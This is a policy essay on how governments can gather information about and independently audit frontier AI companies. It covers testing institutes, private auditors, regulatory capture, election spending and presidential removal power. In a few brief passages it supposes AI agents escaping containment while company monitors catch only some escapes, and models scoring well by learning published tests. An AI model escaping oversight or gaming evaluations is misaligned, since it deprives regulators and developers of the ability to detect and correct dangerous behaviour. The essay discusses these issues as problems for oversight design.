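A regulator can't test a frontier model without access to it, and the company controls that access. The company also holds its own test results and the logs of what its agents did, and it employs most of the people who can interpret them. Officials therefore learn much of what they know about a company from the company itself, as California's lawyers did before they sued OpenAI.

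Access alone would not close this gap, because an agency's examiners would still have to know which few lines in the log files mattered. The engineers best able to tell them work for the company or a rival, at salaries that governments rarely match. Still, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). They also credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release.

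### What each source of information can miss

Requiring companies to disclose information is the easiest way for a regulator to learn more. The EU already does this through formal requests for information, and it can fine a company for a false answer. But a company can mislead officials with true statements. Suppose it runs ten slightly different versions of a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, and the model refuses 99% of the time in one version and 80% in another. The company could report only the 99% without saying anything false. Officials would have to ask for the results of all ten versions, which they can do only if they suspect there were several.

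A regulator can learn about harm and near misses from incident reports, but a company can only report the incidents it notices. Suppose one developer's agents escape 20 times in a year and its monitors catch 90% of the escapes, so it reports 18. A careless rival has 50 escapes, catches 20% of them and reports 10, so it looks safer despite having more escapes. A regulator should therefore examine how a company looks for incidents before drawing any conclusion from how many it reports.

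Employees can reveal what their managers hid. Mätzler notes that the EU AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for businesses that build products on someone else's model. The European Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). None of this helps with a danger that nobody at the company has noticed, and an engineer who sees only part of a project may raise a false alarm.

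Government testing doesn't rely on the company's word, but it can miss rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts at a task. Testers who run the task 500 times have a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and they need about 3,000 runs to cut that chance to 5%. If customers then run the task a million times, they will encounter the fault about 1,000 times. Agents are harder to test because they can reach a correct result in a dangerous way. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gave the example in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* of an agent that books the right flight but makes a huge mistake in the process.

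Models can also learn a published test, so a good score may reflect little more than familiarity. Governments therefore need tests that developers have never seen. The American testing centre developed one with a private firm, Scale AI. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

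An evaluator who works inside a company for months can learn things that no test of a finished model reveals, such as that engineers asked for another month and their managers refused. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit such embedded evaluators, but the companies can limit their access or drop them altogether, as the Associated Press points out. An evaluator who works alongside the people she is checking may also come to share their views. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and they rotate the lead examiners partly for that reason.

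### Two testers and one regulator

Three public bodies do most of the official work on frontier models in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The American one was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Only the EU AI Office is a regulator, while the other two test models by agreement.

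| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Research organisation within a government department | Division of the Commerce Department | Part of the European Commission |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very small, with no permanent head | 125 to 140 on different counts, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit |
| Money | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | Within the Commission's budget |
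| Power over companies | None | None | Can demand documents and model access, order corrections, and fine |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | No routine review before release |

Mint's *AI oversight* describes Britain's AISI as the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an extra £120 million in funding. But companies may refuse to give it access to their models. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, and by October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express's *UK given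 access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI does not yet have a legal right to see models, though Parliament could give it one. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute has shown it can be candid without legal powers. In a letter to Burnham that it published the same day, it wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

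CAISSI has about an eighth of AISI's budget, though most frontier developers are American. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still develops tests, as the chemistry project shows, but outsiders can no longer use its reports to judge how good its examiners are.

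The President's order of 2 June assigns the most sensitive American testing to the intelligence and security agencies, which measure models' hacking ability against a classified standard. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. If the standard has to stay secret, a second group with security clearances could check the NSA's work.

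The EU AI Office can compel answers, but it has few people to assess them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 people work in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), had counted 36 in July. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027 to the two units that handle compliance and advanced models, which had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would make 111. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisors for general-purpose models by 2030, a figure that Lawfare cites in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

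Legal powers did not get the EU quick access either. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. A company cannot obey a European order to hand over a model if American law forbids it. The Commission could keep the model off the European market until it was tested, but the Commission still wouldn't know what the model could do to Europeans from outside that market.

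The small number of frontier developers makes these staffing figures less discouraging. Forty good examiners split among eight developers would be five for each. Five people could follow a company's main safety decisions fairly closely, but they could not repeat its tests, which may take hundreds of engineers and a great deal of computing power. A regulator this size would have to choose a few claims to check thoroughly or get help from private firms.

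### Private regulators under licence

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to get that help. Government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license private regulators, which would devise their own methods of achieving those outcomes. Each AI company would have to choose and pay one of these regulators, and could switch to another. Government would check the private regulators' results and could take away their licences.

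Hadfield and Clark argue that officials lack the skill and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry lacks the legitimacy to decide how much risk the public should bear. Under their scheme, elected governments would still decide how much risk to accept, while private regulators would compete to invent better ways of measuring and reducing it. A private regulator that found a cheaper and more accurate test would win clients.

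The plan works best when bad results are frequent. An agency can tell within a year or two if cars overseen by one private regulator crash twice as much as those overseen by another. With catastrophes, there may be none to count. Suppose a lax regulator's clients have a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster. That regulator has an 82% chance of a perfect record over ten years, and meanwhile it may be winning clients from stricter competitors. Government would have to judge the regulator's methods, which requires much of the expertise that the plan was meant to let it do without.

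California has begun to build something similar. Newsom signed two laws in 2026 and ordered state agencies to implement them quickly, according to Random Lengths News. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The governor's announcement does not specify who will choose, pay or dismiss these auditors. His expert advisers, including Hadfield, have since recommended making independent testing compulsory.

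The 2025 draft of SB 813 followed Hadfield and Clark more closely. The attorney general would have licensed the private bodies and could have revoked their licences. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued over an injury. That would have given developers a strong incentive to find a body willing to certify them. A register such as AB 1405's can exclude unqualified or dishonest auditors, but by itself it leaves developers free to look for a lenient one among the rest.

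Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to get outside audits. Because the duty falls on the developer, the developer will presumably hire and pay the auditor, and replace it if the two disagree, unless state officials make rules to prevent this. Developers would also hire the licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act and the auditors under the White House accord.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's AISI to help set the requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service to certify the firms that meet them. Certification would help buyers avoid incompetent testers, but a competent tester can still be too eager to please its clients. Researchers have measured the effect of this in two other industries.

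### What happens when the client pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor. The regulator approved the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator's help and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

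The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the readings at some of the factories to check whether the auditors had reported them correctly. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

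Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the most common air pollutant, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as they would if auditors had made up passing numbers. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported honestly under the reformed system but kept misreporting under the old one, which their incentives could explain but their character and training could not.

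The factories in the reformed group also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest ones made most of the cuts, and they had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme offenders. Better information changed behaviour because the regulator could punish the factories it exposed. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat readings mattered most.

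*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Drivers had to have their cars tested, but they chose the inspector from more than 11,000 competing private garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

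The state regulated the price of a test, so a garage couldn't easily attract drivers by charging less, but it could offer leniency. The study found only an association, so garages in crowded areas may have differed in other ways. But the loss of customers after a failed test fits the explanation well. New York licensed the garages and could punish cheating, but this didn't stop it.

This is a serious problem for regulatory markets. Competition is supposed to improve private regulators, but an AI company that wants to release a model may value a quick pass more than a thorough examination. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to shut down regulators that fall short, as New York could. But a state agency would notice a garage that passes too many dirty cars far more easily than an evaluator that was too lenient in judging a model's ability to deceive.

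### The Boeing 737 MAX

Amodei called for an AI agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has an excellent long-term safety record and one notorious failure. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing selected these employees itself. Boeing also paid them, and they reported to Boeing managers.

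The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had new software called MCAS. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. During development Boeing roughly quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time. MCAS could act on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

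In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions, found that different groups of FAA staff had each known only parts of how MCAS worked, so nobody at the agency was well placed to see the danger of the whole system. The panel also found that certification documents had not been fully updated to reflect design changes, and it saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on those of its employees who were working on the FAA's behalf.

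In September 2020, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and had considered the result catastrophic. Some of the FAA's representatives within Boeing knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees in the scheme.

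The FAA also failed to act on what it knew. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It told airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. The agency already had this estimate, so better reporting would not have helped.

An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable, finding in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was effective and worth keeping. Both views have some truth, since American airlines had flown for years with very few deaths under the same system. Congress kept delegation but changed it that December. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and the law forbids managers to interfere with their work.

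### Rules for checking AI companies

These cases suggest that a company should not choose its auditor or be able to dismiss it. Suppose an audit firm earns $3 million a year from a developer and believes that a bad report would give it a 50% chance of losing the next four years' fees. Reporting honestly then has an expected cost of $6 million. A false report would cost the firm $20 million if discovered, but with only a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost is $1 million. The regulator could make honesty the less expensive choice by raising the chance of discovery above 30%. But if a public body assigned the auditor and the developer could not replace it, honesty would no longer put those fees at risk, and even a small chance of discovery would make lying more expensive.

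The developer can still cover the cost if the money passes through a common fund. A levy of 0.1% on a company with annual revenue of $40 billion would raise $40 million, four times what CAISSI receives in a year. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, funded by the industry and supervised by a public agency. It could pay market salaries, which government often can't. Mark would give each member company a seat on the board, alongside independent directors, and concedes that capture is a real concern. The companies' seats seem the weakest part of the plan, because they would restore some of the influence the common fund removes.

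The Federation of American Scientists proposes using existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess AI developers. These centres take no money from those developers, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Using them would answer Gottheimer's objection, reported by MeriTalk, that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. But because the centres depend on government contracts, they would find it harder to contradict the agency that pays them than to resist pressure from a company.

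Boeing's case also shows that a regulator can delegate measurements but needs its own experts to put the results together. Someone at the agency must understand the whole system well enough to ask why a number has changed. An approval should also lapse when the product changes significantly. AI developers often change their models by retraining them or giving them new tools, and a harmless model may become harmful once it has internet access. Gottheimer's bill would require a new review after a substantial modification.

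Some of this would be hard to apply to AI. Gujarat had many factories and enough auditors to assign at random, but there are only a few frontier developers and, according to Lawfare, very few outsiders qualified to assess their models. If four firms can do the work and two of them already advise the developer, only two are left to draw from. A new auditor may also need months to learn a company's systems, so fixed terms of perhaps three years, which neither side could cut short, would be a reasonable compromise. Each additional person with access to a model could leak it, so auditors would often have to work on the company's premises or in a government facility.

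The repeat readings are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and learn whether the auditor lied. A second evaluator of an AI model can repeat some tests, such as how often the model refuses a dangerous request, but may honestly disagree with the first about whether the company's whole case for safety is convincing. A regulator would need to know which evaluators are good at finding problems, even though nobody knows how many problems there are to find.

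A regulator could plant flaws to test its own examiners, and also to estimate how many flaws an evaluator has missed. If the regulator hides 20 flaws in a test version of a model and the evaluator finds 15, the evaluator has caught 75% of them. If the evaluator also finds six real flaws that nobody planted, there are probably about eight in total, and it has missed two. Software engineers have used this method for decades to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. The estimate depends on real flaws being as easy to find as planted ones, and a regulator can only plant the kinds of flaw it has thought of.

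## Independence from industry and from politicians

An examiner who finds a dangerous flaw in a model still has to report it, and her superiors have to act on it. They may be reluctant if the developer is a generous donor, a likely future employer or a friend of the president. Industry and politicians threaten an agency's independence in different ways, and a safeguard against one can leave the agency more exposed to the other.

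### Why industries tend to win

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His article became the founding text of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

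Stigler argued that an industry can benefit from powers only the state has, to tax people and to forbid them to trade. It can use those powers to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He thought keeping out rivals was usually worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share the money. American oil companies, for example, had obtained limits on imports that cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices.

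That came to about $25 for each American. Hardly anyone would study oil policy or organise a campaign to save $25, but the limits were worth about $2.5 billion to a much smaller number of firms. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries makes determined enemies of them all, while the voters whose money he has saved barely notice. The industries can reward a friendlier candidate with votes, campaign contributions or business for his law firm. A few large firms can also share the cost of lobbying more easily than millions of consumers can, an idea that Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Frontier AI companies fit this description well, since there are few of them and the rules could cost or save each of them billions.

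Stigler's best evidence came from the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He found that limits were lower where the average rail journey was short, and higher where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where its members were numerous and lived in large cities, but more than half of his estimates were too uncertain to support this.

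According to a later appraisal in ProMarket, George Stigler's most famous sentence is an overclaim. His own figures show that political influence doesn't always favour the biggest firms. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest only 3.8%. Safety rules may instead favour large firms, because the fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small ones. Conversable Economist (2022) reports that Peltzman sees this in drug approval and in the 2010 banking reforms, even if such rules do good overall.

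### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people diagnose capture much too readily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things" as it grew older. Scholars have quoted him ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission, but his prediction doesn't show what the commission went on to do.

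Showing that an industry gained from a rule does not prove regulatory capture, because almost every rule makes somebody richer. Carpenter and Moss would ask anyone alleging capture to state what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused a good part of it.

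Suppose a developer asks the Commerce Department to lift a suspension early, and the department agrees. If the examiners had already found the flaw fixed, the two sides agreed independently. If the developer sent a new test that changed the examiners' minds, that was influence a good regulator should allow. If the flaw was still there and officials gave in to the developer's pressure, the decision served the company at the public's expense. A pattern of such decisions would be capture, a word Carpenter and Moss reserve for consistent or repeated bias.

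They admit that their standard will miss some real cases. It is a fair standard for accusing an existing agency, but legislators designing a new agency should take precautions on much weaker evidence.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a fully independent AI regulator would make the country better off by 100. If industry pressure reduces that gain to 40, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the public is still better off with the regulator than without one. If the result is −20, the capture is strong, and the country should replace the agency or abolish it. They suspect that most regulatory systems suffer from weak capture and that strong capture is far less common. Capture is hard to measure, as ProMarket notes, so people can honestly disagree about whether a particular case is weak or strong.

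### How influence reaches officials

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others, or supply the standards and measurements that officials adopt by default. Thirteen mentioned companies and trade associations lobbying legislators. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies direct research or promote particular researchers. Nine mentioned information management, seven the industry's high status, and seven its influence on the media. The experts mainly feared that this influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals.

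These counts show which kinds of influence well-informed people had noticed by 2024, but not how much each kind changed policy. Neither campaign money nor jobs for former officials is among the six most common answers. The interviews took place before AI companies' executives and investors began spending heavily on elections.

Regulators' dependence on information from companies is probably the hardest problem to fix. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists it, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the reasons that technology industries are prone to regulatory capture. An honest official who can check only half of what a company tells her will make more mistakes in its favour than against it, because the company chooses what to tell her.

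A more familiar worry is that officials may go easy on companies they hope to work for. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications regulator that made several decisions the industry liked. A little over a year later, a commissioner whose vote had been pivotal left for a senior post at a company the agency regulated. They consider capture plausible in that case but not proven. An official who hopes to work for an AI developer may instead be strict with it to show how much she knows.

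Officials can also come to share an industry's outlook without expecting anything in return. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, accepts that capture can happen without corruption. People who trained together and read the same papers will often agree about which dangers are serious. If the industry's engineers are frightened, this shared outlook could even make the regulator stricter, but the regulator would still be relying on the companies' judgment.

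Lobbying is the most visible channel of industry influence. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites as an example of capture a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the duties for high-risk systems narrowly when applying them to general-purpose AI. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the white paper shows only that OpenAI wanted a lighter rule and asked for it.

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, according to Lau and colleagues. By the following May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. Officials argued that such sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology, so they may have agreed with Nvidia on the merits.

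### Money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

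| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Primary contest over Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

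The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost even though his supporters' network outspent its rival, Leading the Future, by almost two to one. His defeat also hurt Leading the Future, because Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to it after OpenAI's employees protested. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that its funders opposed.

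Campaign money can also work as a threat. A legislator who watched Bores lose may decide not to introduce a bill, and there will be no public record of that decision. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks that after these elections members will fear the voters more than the AI money. He may be right about bills the public notices, but Stigler's argument applies best to obscure clauses that few voters will read. One determined group can also block or dilute a bill more easily than another can pass it.

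The technology industry's richest donors spent far more than either network. Musk put more than $445 million into the elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. These donors care about many things besides AI, so counting all of their money as spending on AI policy would be misleading.

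### When companies help to write the rules

Public First backed Celeste Maloy, among other candidates, and she later helped write the outline of the SAFE AI Act. This is not evidence that the donors shaped her proposal. But anyone who suspects a legislator of favouring light rules because Brockman's network supported her should be equally suspicious of one who favours strict rules and has support from Amodei's network.

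Anthropic's draft bill is a harder case, because the company wrote the text. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind it would apply only to companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Since small companies would be exempt, this isn't the simple barrier to newcomers that Stigler would expect. Other parts would suit Anthropic. The bill would override some state laws and strip every federal agency except the Commerce Department of the power to suspend a model. Anthropic could reply that companies need one clear set of rules and protection from arbitrary orders. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Anthropic has acted deliberately to influence policy, but policy hasn't changed yet.

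OpenAI's position is less consistent. The company has asked California for a stronger law, while its president, Greg Brockman, personally paid for a campaign against strict regulation. His donations are not company policy, and many OpenAI employees objected to them. Still, when OpenAI asks for rules, legislators have good reason to check which political campaigns its leaders fund.

A company may support a bill because it wants to capture the regulator, because it wants rules that also bind its rivals, or because it wants to look responsible. Legislators could learn which by amending the bill. A company that wants common rules should accept higher penalties and more intrusive inspections, as long as its rivals face them too. A company that wants capture will lose interest when legislators remove its protection from lawsuits or state laws. A company that only wants to look responsible will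 praise the bill in public but do little to get it passed, or leave a trade association to oppose it.

A company's response to Representative Trahan's plan to let stricter state laws survive is an imperfect test of its motives, because it could sincerely want demanding rules and also want them to be the same everywhere. Its response to tougher penalties would be better evidence. Legislators can use a good clause without first knowing a company's motives. They can ask independent experts what each part of the text would do, and require companies to disclose which parts they wrote.

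### The levers that politicians hold

Politicians can control an agency without giving it an improper order. The president chooses its head, usually with the Senate's consent, and can pick someone who dislikes the agency's work or leave the post empty. A weak agency with no permanent leader will rarely confront a powerful company. Congress can cut the agency's budget until it has too few examiners to do its job. The American testing centre, CAISI, has had a tiny budget and has lost directors in quick succession.

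The threat of dismissal is most effective when nobody has to carry it out. An official who expects to lose her job for suspending a favoured company's model may never open an investigation, and outsiders will see no interference.

Congress has long tried to protect some agencies by putting them under boards whose members serve long terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which it created in 1914, has five seats with seven-year terms, and no party may hold more than three. By law the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. That left two commissioners, both Republicans, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor*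 (2026).

### Trump v. Slaughter

Slaughter sued and lost. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to dismiss the people who use it on his behalf. Roberts wrote that the first Congress had accepted this in 1789, and that the Court had confirmed it in a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster.

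The obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners because the Court then considered their work mainly judicial and legislative. Roberts answered that the FTC now writes binding rules, investigates businesses, brings lawsuits and enforces some 80 statutes, all of which is executive work. The Court overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision. Roberts also doubted that freedom from the president makes officials neutral, saying it often leaves them more subservient to Congress.

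Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, called the decision "grievously wrong" and wrote that it gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown" (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The ruling affects far more than the FTC. Ballotpedia counts about 80 federal agencies with features of independence. The Court had already allowed Trump to dismiss members of boards that handle labour relations, civil-service disputes and unsafe consumer products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

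The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is a possible exception. On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Fed governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her case continued. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) calls that ruling narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Court also relied on the long tradition of keeping monetary policy apart from the president, according to HR Dive, and a new AI agency would have no such tradition.

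If Congress creates an AI agency that can write rules, investigate developers and punish them, the president will almost certainly be able to dismiss its leaders at any time. A seven-year term would then only limit how long an official could serve without reappointment. Reserving seats for the other party would achieve little, because the president could remove whoever held them. The ruling makes no difference to the FRONTIER Act, because presidents have always been able to dismiss the Commerce Secretary. It matters more for a separate body such as the AI Safety Board that Senators Schatz and Warner have proposed.

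The Court did not require the president to control an office that exercises no executive power, so Congress might be able to protect a body that only tests models and publishes the results. Nobody knows how far this exception goes. If the body's verdict automatically banned a model, the courts would probably treat that as executive power.

Congress could also do as Anthropic's draft would and leave the final decision to judges, whom the president cannot dismiss. A president who wanted to punish a company could then not stop its model on his own. But he could still protect a friendly company by keeping the Commerce Department from going to court.

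### Political pressure in 2026

The Trump administration's clash with Anthropic began over a military contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed in February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that would also restrict military contractors' use of its models.

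The administration said that it didn't intend to use the models in either way, that the law already set limits, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

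A government may reasonably decline to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. Restricting that supplier's business with other companies goes much further and would discourage any developer from refusing a government request. No AI safety regulator took part in the dispute, so the lack of one does not protect AI companies from political pressure. But an agency that could suspend models would give a vindictive president one more way to apply that pressure, unless the law limited the agency's reasons for acting and a court could review them.

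In October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The president can reasonably want someone he trusts to coordinate policy across departments, and an intelligence chief can see secret evidence that most officials cannot. But an office this close to the president would be a poor judge of whether a particular company's model was safe, because outsiders could not tell whether it had acted out of concern about danger or political loyalty.

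Chip exports raise the opposite concern, that officials may go easy on a favoured company. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

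The order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer, and sending a case to prosecutors can be a way of taking it more seriously. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, though only after the press and Congress took an interest. To judge whether Nvidia received special treatment, investigators would need to know who ordered the transfer, what the lawyers had said and what the prosecutors then did. House Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The inquiry alone doesn't show that they did. But under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary would decide whether to suspend a model, so clear rules about such holdings would protect both the public and an honest secretary.

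### Which safeguards still work

After *Slaughter*, the president can remove an American official before her fixed term ends. The term protects her mainly by making an early dismissal more conspicuous, so that people will ask why it happened. Congress could strengthen this effect by requiring a written explanation, though a court might strike down the requirement.

Secure funding can protect an agency from legislators, but it can't protect the agency from its own director. Congress funded the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau through the Federal Reserve so that it would not depend on yearly budgets, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, chosen by Trump, declined to request the next payment. Industry fees can also give an agency an incentive to approve models if it earns more by approving more of them. A yearly levy, set by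 law and payable whatever the agency decides, avoids this.

Cooling-off periods bar officials from working for a company for some time after they leave government. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer but don't remove it. If an examiner could earn an extra $300,000 a year at a developer over the next ten years, a two-year ban would still leave her $2.4 million to gain. A ten-year ban would remove the temptation, but it would probably also deter most applicants. A sensible compromise would be a long ban on joining any company she had examined and a short ban on joining the rest of the industry.

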